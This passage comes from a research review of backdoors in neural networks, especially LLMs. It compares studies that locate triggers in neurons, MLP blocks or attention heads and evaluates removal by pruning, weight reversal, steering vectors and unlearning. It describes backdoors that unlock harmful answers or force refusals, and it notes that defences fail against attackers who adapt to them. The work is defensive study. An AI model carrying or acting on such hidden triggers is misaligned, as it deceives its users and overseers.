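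*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) comes closer to testing single neurons by applying a pruning mask to individual entries of the token lists in ViT-B/16 networks trained on traffic signs. The masks reduced median attack success to below 7% for a sticker trigger and to almost zero for BPP, but success remained at 67–73% for an attack whose trigger depends on the image. Karayalçin and colleagues did stop this attack on CIFAR-100 by changing weights, but they knew the trigger, whereas the masking method works without that information. A poor search could therefore also explain the difference. Single entries seem adequate to describe some backdoors in transformers, but perhaps not others.

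One argument for signature neurons is that convolutional channels are often more separable. Each channel has its own filter and passes through ReLU separately, which favors learning a feature in a single channel. The networks in earlier sections where removing less than 1% of neurons worked were convolutional. The same study on pruning masks covers 288 combinations of attack, dataset, poisoning rate and convolutional architecture. With 100 clean images per class, its method left a median attack success of 4.2%, but the median loss of clean accuracy was 6.5%.

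How separable the neurons are still depends on the network and the method. Under the same conditions, ANP left a median attack success of 16.7% and reconstructive neuron pruning left 80.6%. *BackdoorBench* measures separability more directly. For each neuron, it takes the images that activate the neuron most strongly and calculates the share that contain the trigger, then records the highest share in each layer. In VGG19, a convolutional network without shortcut connections between layers, this highest share varied widely between attacks and sometimes stayed low even in late layers. It was much more stable in the two architectures that have such connections.

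### When pruning failed

In its original tests, fine-pruning completely removed a face-recognition backdoor triggered by sunglasses. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) trained the same backdoor with different hyperparameters, such as learning rate or batch size, and found networks in which clean inputs also activated the backdoor neurons. In their comparison of defences, fine-pruning only lowered the success rate of a sunglasses attack from almost 100% to 96%.

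This refutes fine-pruning's assumption that backdoor neurons barely activate on clean inputs, but it doesn't refute the existence of signature neurons. An experimenter who had the trigger could still have ranked the neurons by their response to it, then removed them to test whether they carry the backdoor.

The problem has persisted since fine-pruning. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) compares many repair methods and concludes that the properties they rely on are specific to the settings tested, not universal to backdoors. *BackdoorBench* found that the settings of pruning methods strongly affect both attack success and clean accuracy. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) reports that the intensity of backdoor training also strongly affects how hard the backdoor is to detect in language models. An attacker who knows how a defender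 searches for the neurons can make the search less reliable, yet such an attacker was considered for only about 58% of the defences in Abad and colleagues' review.

The other early failure was in network security. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers with five fully connected layers of 512 neurons each to separate attacks from ordinary network traffic. The trigger was a slight variation in the packets' "time to live", a number that limits how long a packet can circulate. Pruning the least active neurons in all layers, only in the last or only in the first did not remove the backdoor, and pruning too many lowered accuracy on normal data.

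Bachl and colleagues calculated how strongly each neuron's activation correlated with the presence of the trigger. The neurons that pruning removed first were not the ones with the highest correlations. Many correlations lay between 0 and 1, so they concluded that most neurons serve both the backdoor and regular data.

The intermediate correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. If half the samples contain the trigger and the trigger raises a neuron's activation by two standard deviations, the correlation is only 0.71, even if the neuron has no other function. Removing neurons in order of their correlation with the trigger would have tested the idea of signature neurons more directly than removing them in order of clean activity.

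Only one variant, pruning the first layer and then training briefly on clean data, had a visible effect. In a newer intrusion-detection experiment whose trigger also used the time to live, Høyheim and colleagues removed the backdoor by cutting connections into the same layer. But they had data containing the trigger, and their network had about 10,500 weights, roughly a hundredth as many as Bachl and colleagues' classifier. Their result therefore shows that a backdoor of this kind can be removable, but not that the 2019 backdoor was.

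Work on transformers for tabular data comes closer to replicating the failure. Pleiter et al. (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, had to remove half of the output neurons in the feed-forward layers before the backdoor disappeared. Clean accuracy fell gradually as they pruned, but retraining restored most of it. They suspect that the backdoor and the clean data share neurons. In *CatBack* (2025), fine-pruning removed the backdoor from one type of transformer on small datasets with two classes but failed on large ones, even after pruning up to 90% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers.

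## Language models: neurons, layers or a spread-out association

The experiments on vision transformers left open whether a backdoor sits in single neurons or in a direction that combines many. The same question arises for language models, which are also transformers. A further complication is that they output text instead of a label.

### Attention, MLP layers and text as a target

A language model reads text as tokens, predicts the next token, adds it to the text and repeats. As in a vision transformer, each token has its list of numbers, and each layer, also called a block, adds two things to it:

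$$h_i = h_{i-1} + a_i + m_i$$

Here $h_i$ is a token's list after block $i$, $a_i$ is the output of the block's attention module and $m_i$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens through several heads, each of which selects earlier tokens and copies information from them. The MLP processes each token separately and contains neurons much like those in an image classifier. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, used in several of the studies below, has 32 blocks, each with 32 heads and 11,008 MLP neurons, for a total of about 1,000 heads and 350,000 neurons.

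The model predicts the first word of its answer from the last token of the prompt. If the trigger comes earlier in the prompt, its effect can reach that token only through attention. Almost any text backdoor therefore relies on attention, but poisoned training may not have to change the attention heads, since they may already copy the necessary information.

The target can be one fixed sentence or a whole class of answers, such as refusals, insults or text in German. For a class, measuring the attack success rate requires a rule for deciding which answers belong to it. Researchers search for an exact phrase, run a program that recognises languages or use another language model to classify the answers. The backdoor may need to control only the first few tokens, because once the model has written "I'm sorry, but", ordinary prediction can supply the rest of a refusal.

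### Early evidence from small models

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, studied GPT-2 models that switch to toxic text after a trigger. Their smallest models, with three layers and 338,000 parameters, learned sequences of words without grammar. In these sequences, positive words followed positive words and negative words followed negative ones, except that one positive trigger word turned the sequence negative. After the trigger, 35% of the model's ten most likely next words were negative.

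Lamparth and Reuel tested each module by replacing its output with its average output over inputs without the trigger. Doing this to any one of the three MLPs reduced the share of negative words to zero. Replacing the second attention module's output left the backdoor intact, but replacing the third's lowered the share to 8%, and replacing the first's made the model's output incoherent. In a version of the model with an additional group of neutral words, replacing the third attention module's output strengthened the backdoor. When they froze the MLPs during poisoning, the model still learned a weak backdoor, but training took 50% longer.

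They concluded that early MLP layers and the trigger's embedding matter most. The embedding is the list of numbers that represents the trigger's tokens at the input to the first layer. They drew the same conclusion for GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters. Because they tested whole modules, their results don't show how many neurons in an MLP were involved.

Backdoors have a more visible effect on attention in text classifiers. *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (2023) measures how much attention each head pays to the trigger. In the top 1% of heads, the average weight on the trigger was 0.89 in backdoored models and 0.21 in clean ones. This is a response test, so it doesn't show whether removing those heads would stop the attack.

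### Undoing the poisoned training block by block

A backdoor's location in a model may depend on the model's size, although Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents it needs hardly does. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, found a far more distributed backdoor in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which has about 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Medium. They compared the model's weights before and after poisoning, reversed the changes in some modules and checked whether the trigger still worked.

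| Changes they reversed | Backdoor afterwards |
|---|---|
| All attention modules | Still works |
| All MLPs | Gone |
| MLPs in fewer than 12 consecutive blocks | Still works |
| MLPs in 12 or more consecutive blocks | Gone |
| MLPs in 4 to 6 blocks, together with attention | Gone |
| None, but MLP changes shuffled between blocks | Still works |

Li and Kim conclude that the MLPs store the association between trigger and behaviour, while attention amplifies the trigger's signal. Their claim that a change in any single block can activate the backdoor is hard to reconcile with the 12-block threshold, because reversing 12 of 32 blocks leaves 20 that could still activate it. A more cautious interpretation is that the changes in many blocks add up, and the backdoor works as long as enough of them remain. This would also explain the shuffling result, since every block adds to the same list of numbers.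 Li and Kim report whether the backdoor survived but not its success rates, so we can't tell how much it weakened at each step.

The experiment makes it unlikely that the backdoor is in a single block. But it doesn't rule out a small set of signature neurons with a few in each block, because Li and Kim reversed the changes to entire MLPs.

### A signature from planted variants

A user who downloads a model doesn't have the weights from before the poisoning, so it would help if the backdoor left a recognisable mark in the finished weights. In some backdoored image classifiers, the final-layer weights leading to the target label look different from those leading to the other labels. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, searched for this mark in nine trojaned models that detect defects or duplicates in source code. They didn't find it,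 even when they had kept the pre-trained weights frozen during poisoning. Both tasks have only two labels, so the target label's weights could be compared with only one other set.

Li and Kim obtain a signature by planting new backdoors in the suspicious model:

1. Take 500 clean examples and make poisoned copies that pair a known trigger with a known behaviour.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on the clean and poisoned examples, and another on the clean examples alone.
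3. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's. Both copies started from the same model, so the effects of the clean data, and any backdoor that was already there, should largely cancel out.
4. Repeat this with other clean examples, triggers and behaviours, six times in all.
5. Score each MLP channel (a neuron with its incoming and outgoing weights) by how much it changed across the variants, and select the highest-scoring ones.
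6. Give the selected channels new random weights, then train briefly on about 200 clean examples.

The score of channel $j$ is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert_2 + \lambda c_j,$$

where $\Delta_{i,j}$ is the channel's change in variant $i$ and $N$ the number of variants. The term $c_j$ is the average cosine similarity between the changes in different variants, with negative values counted as zero. It rewards channels that the planted backdoors push in the same direction, and its weight $\lambda$ is 0.01.

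The subtraction cancels the old backdoor, so the signature shows where the model learns new ones. Li and Kim assume that the attacker's backdoor uses the same channels, and their removal results test that assumption. They also ran a comparison on adapters, which are small sets of additional weights trained on top of a frozen model. They switched off either the selected channels or randomly chosen ones, then applied the same clean training in both cases. The table gives average success rates over five attacks.

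| Model and target behaviour | Before | Adapter: random channels | Adapter: signature | Full model: signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, insults | 28.2% | 6.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, insults | 52.4% | 17.6% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, refusals | 82.0% | 65.4% | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, refusals | 87.7% | 82.8% | 12.9% | 26.5% |
| Mistral-7B, insults | 57.8% | 29.8% | 5.6% | 3.6% |

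(For the refusals on the 13B model, Li and Kim give an average of 84.75% before the repair, but their five figures average 87.7%.)

The comparison with random channels is most informative for refusals, where random removal barely helped. For insults, two of the five attacks on each model had success rates of about 10% or less to begin with, which lowers all the averages.

The signature is large compared with the neuron sets that worked in image classifiers. In the full models, it covers 3% of the MLP channels in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, roughly 10,000 neurons, and 8% in the 13B model. In the adapters, Li and Kim switched off 35–40% of the MLP channels. In one test, though, resetting only 1% of the channels across the model lowered a keyword attack's success from 59.3% to 6.0%. By contrast, reversing the changes in 11 whole MLPs doesn't stop a backdoor. This difference would make sense if each block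 contains a few important neurons, although resetting weights also disrupts a network more than restoring them does.

The evidence that recurring changes reveal the backdoor is weaker than it appears from the removal results. For refusals on the 7B model, scoring channels only by the size of their changes left a success rate of 10.3%, compared with 10.7% for the full score. Scoring only by similar direction left 77.0%. Using more variants did help, lowering the success rate from 40.9% with one variant to 10.7% with six.

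The signature also depends on the behaviour. Li and Kim extracted one from variants that insult the user after a keyword, and it worked against insult backdoors with other triggers. It lowered the success rate of one attack, which combines three triggers, from 60% to 5%. When they used the same signature against a refusal backdoor, the attack still succeeded 84.3% of the time. The main results use signatures built for the type of attack being tested, so a defender would still have to guess the attacker's goal.

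In Mistral-7B, the signature had to include attention heads as well. With 40% of the adapter's MLP channels switched off, a keyword attack still succeeded 53.3% of the time when the signature included two heads, but only 8.1% when it included eight. The conclusion that attention only amplifies the trigger may therefore apply only to LLaMA-2.

### Attention heads that carry the trigger

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported in *Backdoor Attribution* (2026 conference version: *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*) that about 3% of attention heads carry the backdoor. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 examples with a poisoning rate of 10%. They planted three kinds of backdoor, which make the model relabel "World" news as "Sports", give the same fixed refusal to every request, or answer harmful requests.

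To rank the heads, they averaged each head's output at the last token over triggered prompts. They then took prompts without the trigger, replaced one head's output with this average and measured

$$P(y'\mid x,\ \text{head replaced})^{1/|y'|} - P(y'\mid x)^{1/|y'|}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y'$ is the answer the backdoor should produce, and $|y'|$ is its length in tokens. The exponent converts the probability of the whole answer into an average per token, so long answers don't automatically score lower. This is the activation check from the previous section, applied to one head at a time. Setting the top heads to zero on triggered prompts confirmed the ranking.

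| Model and backdoor | Attack success, no heads removed | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, changed label | 100% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| LLaMA-2, fixed refusal | 100% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-2, harmful answers | 75.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5, changed label | 91.9% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
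| Qwen2.5, harmful answers | 78.9% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

Their abstract states that removing about 3% of the heads cuts attack success by more than 90%, but this holds for only two of the six backdoors, both in LLaMA-2. For the fixed-refusal backdoor in Qwen2.5, removing 32 heads had almost no effect, and reduced attack success less than removing 16 did.

Combining the same heads' outputs into a direction works better than switching the heads off. Yu and colleagues added up the average outputs of the top 32 heads on triggered prompts to form a backdoor vector, much like the directions in vision transformers. Subtracting it at the best layer lowered attack success to below 5% for all three LLaMA-2 backdoors and to 0%, 25% and 56% for the three in Qwen2.5. Adding it to prompts without the trigger produced the backdoor's answer 27–100% of the time. Vectors built from 32 random heads left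 attack success at 71–93% when subtracted and produced the answer less than 7% of the time when added. The selected heads therefore contain specific information about the backdoor, even where switching them off doesn't stop it.

#### What a low success rate can hide

The vector has the same weakness as the stored pattern in the trapdoor defence. Yu and colleagues don't subtract the heads' average output on clean prompts, so the vector also contains these heads' normal output. Subtracting the vector could therefore damage the answer as well as the backdoor.

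*Why Attack Success Rate Gives a False Picture of Backdoor Removal* (2026) reproduces the fixed-refusal experiments and examines the model's answers. The original measure counts only the exact sentence "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." By that measure, the attack's success rate with 32 heads removed from LLaMA-2 was 65% in the reproduction, close to the original 70%. But 58 of the 256 answers were variations such as "We are sorry". When every refusal was counted, the attack still succeeded about 99% of the time.

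The post proposes a behavioural attack success rate:

$$1 - \frac{\text{share of good answers after the removal}}{\text{share of good answers expected from the model}}$$

A language model judged the answers and was 95% accurate on a hand-checked sample, about the same as the human. After the backdoor vector was subtracted, LLaMA-2 gave good answers to 30.5% of the triggered prompts, compared with an expected 65.6%. The backdoor therefore still had a behavioural success rate of 54%, which makes the removal about 46% effective, not 95% as suggested by checking for the exact phrase. For Qwen2.5, the behavioural measure lowered the estimated effectiveness from 75% to 28%.

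The choice of measure also affects where the backdoor seems to be. On LLaMA-2, subtracting the vector at layer 20 produced the exact refusal phrase least often, but 69.5% of the answers were a slightly shortened version of it. Subtracting at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers, so an experimenter who used the exact-phrase measure to find the best layer would choose the wrong one.

Removing heads also worsened responses to prompts without the trigger. In Qwen2.5, answers got worse once two heads were removed, before the removal had much effect on the backdoor, and the model began to refuse harmless requests. The behavioural rate can't distinguish this general damage from a surviving backdoor, since both reduce the number of good answers. Telling them apart requires a matching test on clean prompts, which the post includes.

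The same criticism applies in part to Li and Kim. They tested general ability on ten benchmarks and a conversation test, but only on prompts without the trigger. Their results don't show how often the repaired model answered triggered prompts usefully, which would correspond to recovered accuracy in an image classifier.

### A tenth of a percent of the neurons

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) identifies the smallest set of neurons. All the backdoors in the study make a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The method, DeCNIP, first searches for a string of three tokens that makes the model respond to harmful requests as it does to harmless ones. It then compares each MLP unit's average activation on harmful prompts that contain the string with its average on prompts that don't. It flags units whose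 activation rises by more than both a fixed amount and a fixed proportion, or changes sign by a large amount. Finally, it multiplies the weights of these units by a small factor.

Across five models and four attacks, this lowered the average success rate of the attackers' original triggers from 65.2% to 2.5%. The method changed between 0.04% and 0.13% of the units, but in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat this is several hundred units, selected from every layer. The backdoor could therefore involve many blocks, provided that changing a few units in each is enough to disrupt it.

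It is less clear that these units belong to the backdoor. When Li, Han and colleagues multiplied the weights by a factor close to zero, the models became much worse at coding and conversation, which shouldn't happen if the neurons respond only to a trigger. The damage probably occurred because the fixed threshold tends to select units with very large activations, which the models may also need for ordinary text. None of the seven defences in their comparison removes random units or units with equally large activations. Fine-tuning on safety examples, which doesn't involve locating neurons, brought the success rate to between 1% and 3% on three of the five models.

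Some of the strings found by the search may exploit a general weakness in the model's refusals instead of the backdoor. The search builds on GCG, a technique for finding strings that make ordinary models answer harmful requests, and the strings it found looked nothing like the real triggers. The method's success against the original triggers shows that the found strings and the triggers affect some of the same units, but these could be units involved in refusing. Running the search on a model without a backdoor would help to distinguish the two explanations. In the experiments, the rule for accepting a string also depended on the original trigger's success rate, which a real defender wouldn't know.

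### Whether the findings conflict

| Study | Behaviours | Test | Components it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and Reuel | Toxic text | Replace a module's output with its average | Early MLPs and trigger embeddings |
| Li and Kim | Insults, refusals, malicious code | Reverse or reset weights | Many MLP blocks, plus some heads in Mistral |
| Yu and colleagues | Changed label, fixed refusal, harmful answers | Set heads to zero, add or subtract a vector | 32 attention heads |
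| Li, Han and colleagues | Harmful answers | Weaken MLP units | About 0.1% of units, in all layers |

The studies disagree most sharply about attention in LLaMA-2, possibly because they tested it differently. Li and Kim reversed the changes that poisoning had made to the attention modules, which left the original heads in place, while Yu and colleagues switched heads off. If a head already copied unusual words to the end of the prompt before the poisoning, and the poisoned MLPs learned to react to one of those words, reversing the attention changes would leave the backdoor working, but switching off the head would stop it. Li and Kim's test shows where training stored the backdoor, and Yu and colleagues' test shows which components carry its signal when the model runs.

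*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* provides evidence that backdoors reuse existing attention heads. It covers models with 1 to 24 billion parameters that learned during pretraining to switch languages after a trigger. The top heads for processing the trigger overlapped with those that normally determine the output language, with a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.18 to 0.43. If the lists are equally long, 31–60% of the heads on each are also on the other. Removing the shared heads would probably harm the model's normal control of its output language.

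Late layers can also mislead a search for the components that control a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a trigger that switches a model's output to French, using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits the model's activations into many patterns. Two late-layer patterns were among the 20 largest contributors to French output on 92% of prompts, but changing them did not control the backdoor. They help produce the French output after earlier layers have already determined the switch, so ranking components by contribution alone would wrongly select them.

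The type of behaviour also matters, as do the model and the test. When Yu and colleagues switched off heads, the fixed refusal was the hardest backdoor to remove in both models, while the harmful-answer backdoor in LLaMA-2 depended strongly on a few heads. Unlocking harmful answers may require fewer components, because the model already has the knowledge and only needs to stop refusing. But in Qwen2.5 the same backdoor still worked more than half the time with 32 heads removed, and it was the hardest of that model's three backdoors to suppress with the backdoor vector.

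The result can also depend on how a head is disabled. The 2025 version of *Backdoor Collapse* makes a head attend equally to all earlier tokens instead of selectively. In the most sensitive layers, doing this to one head reduced attack success by 38–60%, whereas zeroing the top head barely affected five of Yu and colleagues' six backdoors. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* reports that triggers make attention heads unusually similar to one another, which suggests that many heads respond to the trigger.

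No two of these studies apply the same test to the same backdoor, so they don't refute one another. The case for a small set of signature neurons is still weaker in language models than in convolutional networks, because the smallest set contains units that the model needs for ordinary text, and the more careful tests point to groups of components in several layers. *SafeSeek*, by Yu, Fu and colleagues, therefore uses optimisation to search for complete circuits instead of ranking heads or neurons individually.

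### Using known backdoors against unknown ones

If different backdoors share part of their mechanism, a defender could disable an unknown one by working on a known one. Li and Kim's planted variants and the dummy-trigger defence of Iwahana and colleagues both rely on this overlap. Two other methods train the whole model instead of searching for neurons.

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Locphylax, in which the defender plants two triggers, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", that both produce the answer "What can I say". An extra loss term makes the final-layer activations for the two triggers more similar. The defender then trains the model to respond normally when either trigger is present.

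The attacker's trigger often starts to produce the planted answer too, so correcting that answer also corrects the response to the unknown trigger. In film-review classification, Locphylax lowered average attack success from 95.6% to 5.9% on Mistral-7B, from 95.0% to 2.9% on Llama-3-8B and from 99.3% to 4.4% on Qwen2.5-7B. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples, attack success was still 41%, 90% and 90%, respectively. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed about the same or rose slightly with Locphylax.

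Lin and colleagues found that activations for the known and unknown triggers formed a single cluster in the final layer but were arranged in a more complex way in layer 17. The final layer directly determines the next token, so triggers that lead to the same answer should produce similar activations there. The cluster is consistent with their explanation that the planted answer overwrites the old one, but it is poor evidence that the backdoors used the same neurons before the defender intervened.

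Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested the sharing more directly. They put eight backdoors into six models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was three unusual words, and the backdoors switched the text to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or produced "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They then removed one backdoor at a time by training on text in which an ordinary continuation followed that backdoor's trigger.

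In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing the Bob backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers didn't weaken the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the effect. In all the models, removing other kinds of backdoor hardly affected the two fixed-sentence backdoors, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others. The fixed refusal similarly survived the removal of heads in Yu and colleagues' experiments. A defender therefore can't assume that removing a known backdoor will remove every unknown one.

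To find out why some removals transfer, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal shifted the output of every attention head and MLP. Write $\bar d_i$ for the list of average shifts caused by removal $i$. The distance between two removals is

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \lVert \bar d_i - \bar d_j\rVert_1,$$

the sum of the differences over all components. Transfer tended to occur when this distance was small. However, the measure compares only how much each component changed. Two removals could shift the same head by equal amounts in different directions and have a distance of zero, so a small distance is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it appears.

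The triggers' similar form could also explain part of the transfer. A model trained to ignore one group of three rare words may learn to ignore similar groups, regardless of which components the backdoors use. In one family of models, the language-switching backdoors were planted during pretraining and the others during later training. Bouger and colleagues report that removal can transfer between backdoors from the two stages, which makes it less likely that the transfer depends on planting all the backdoors together. A harder test would use a different kind of trigger for the attacker's backdoor, such as a writing style or a topic.
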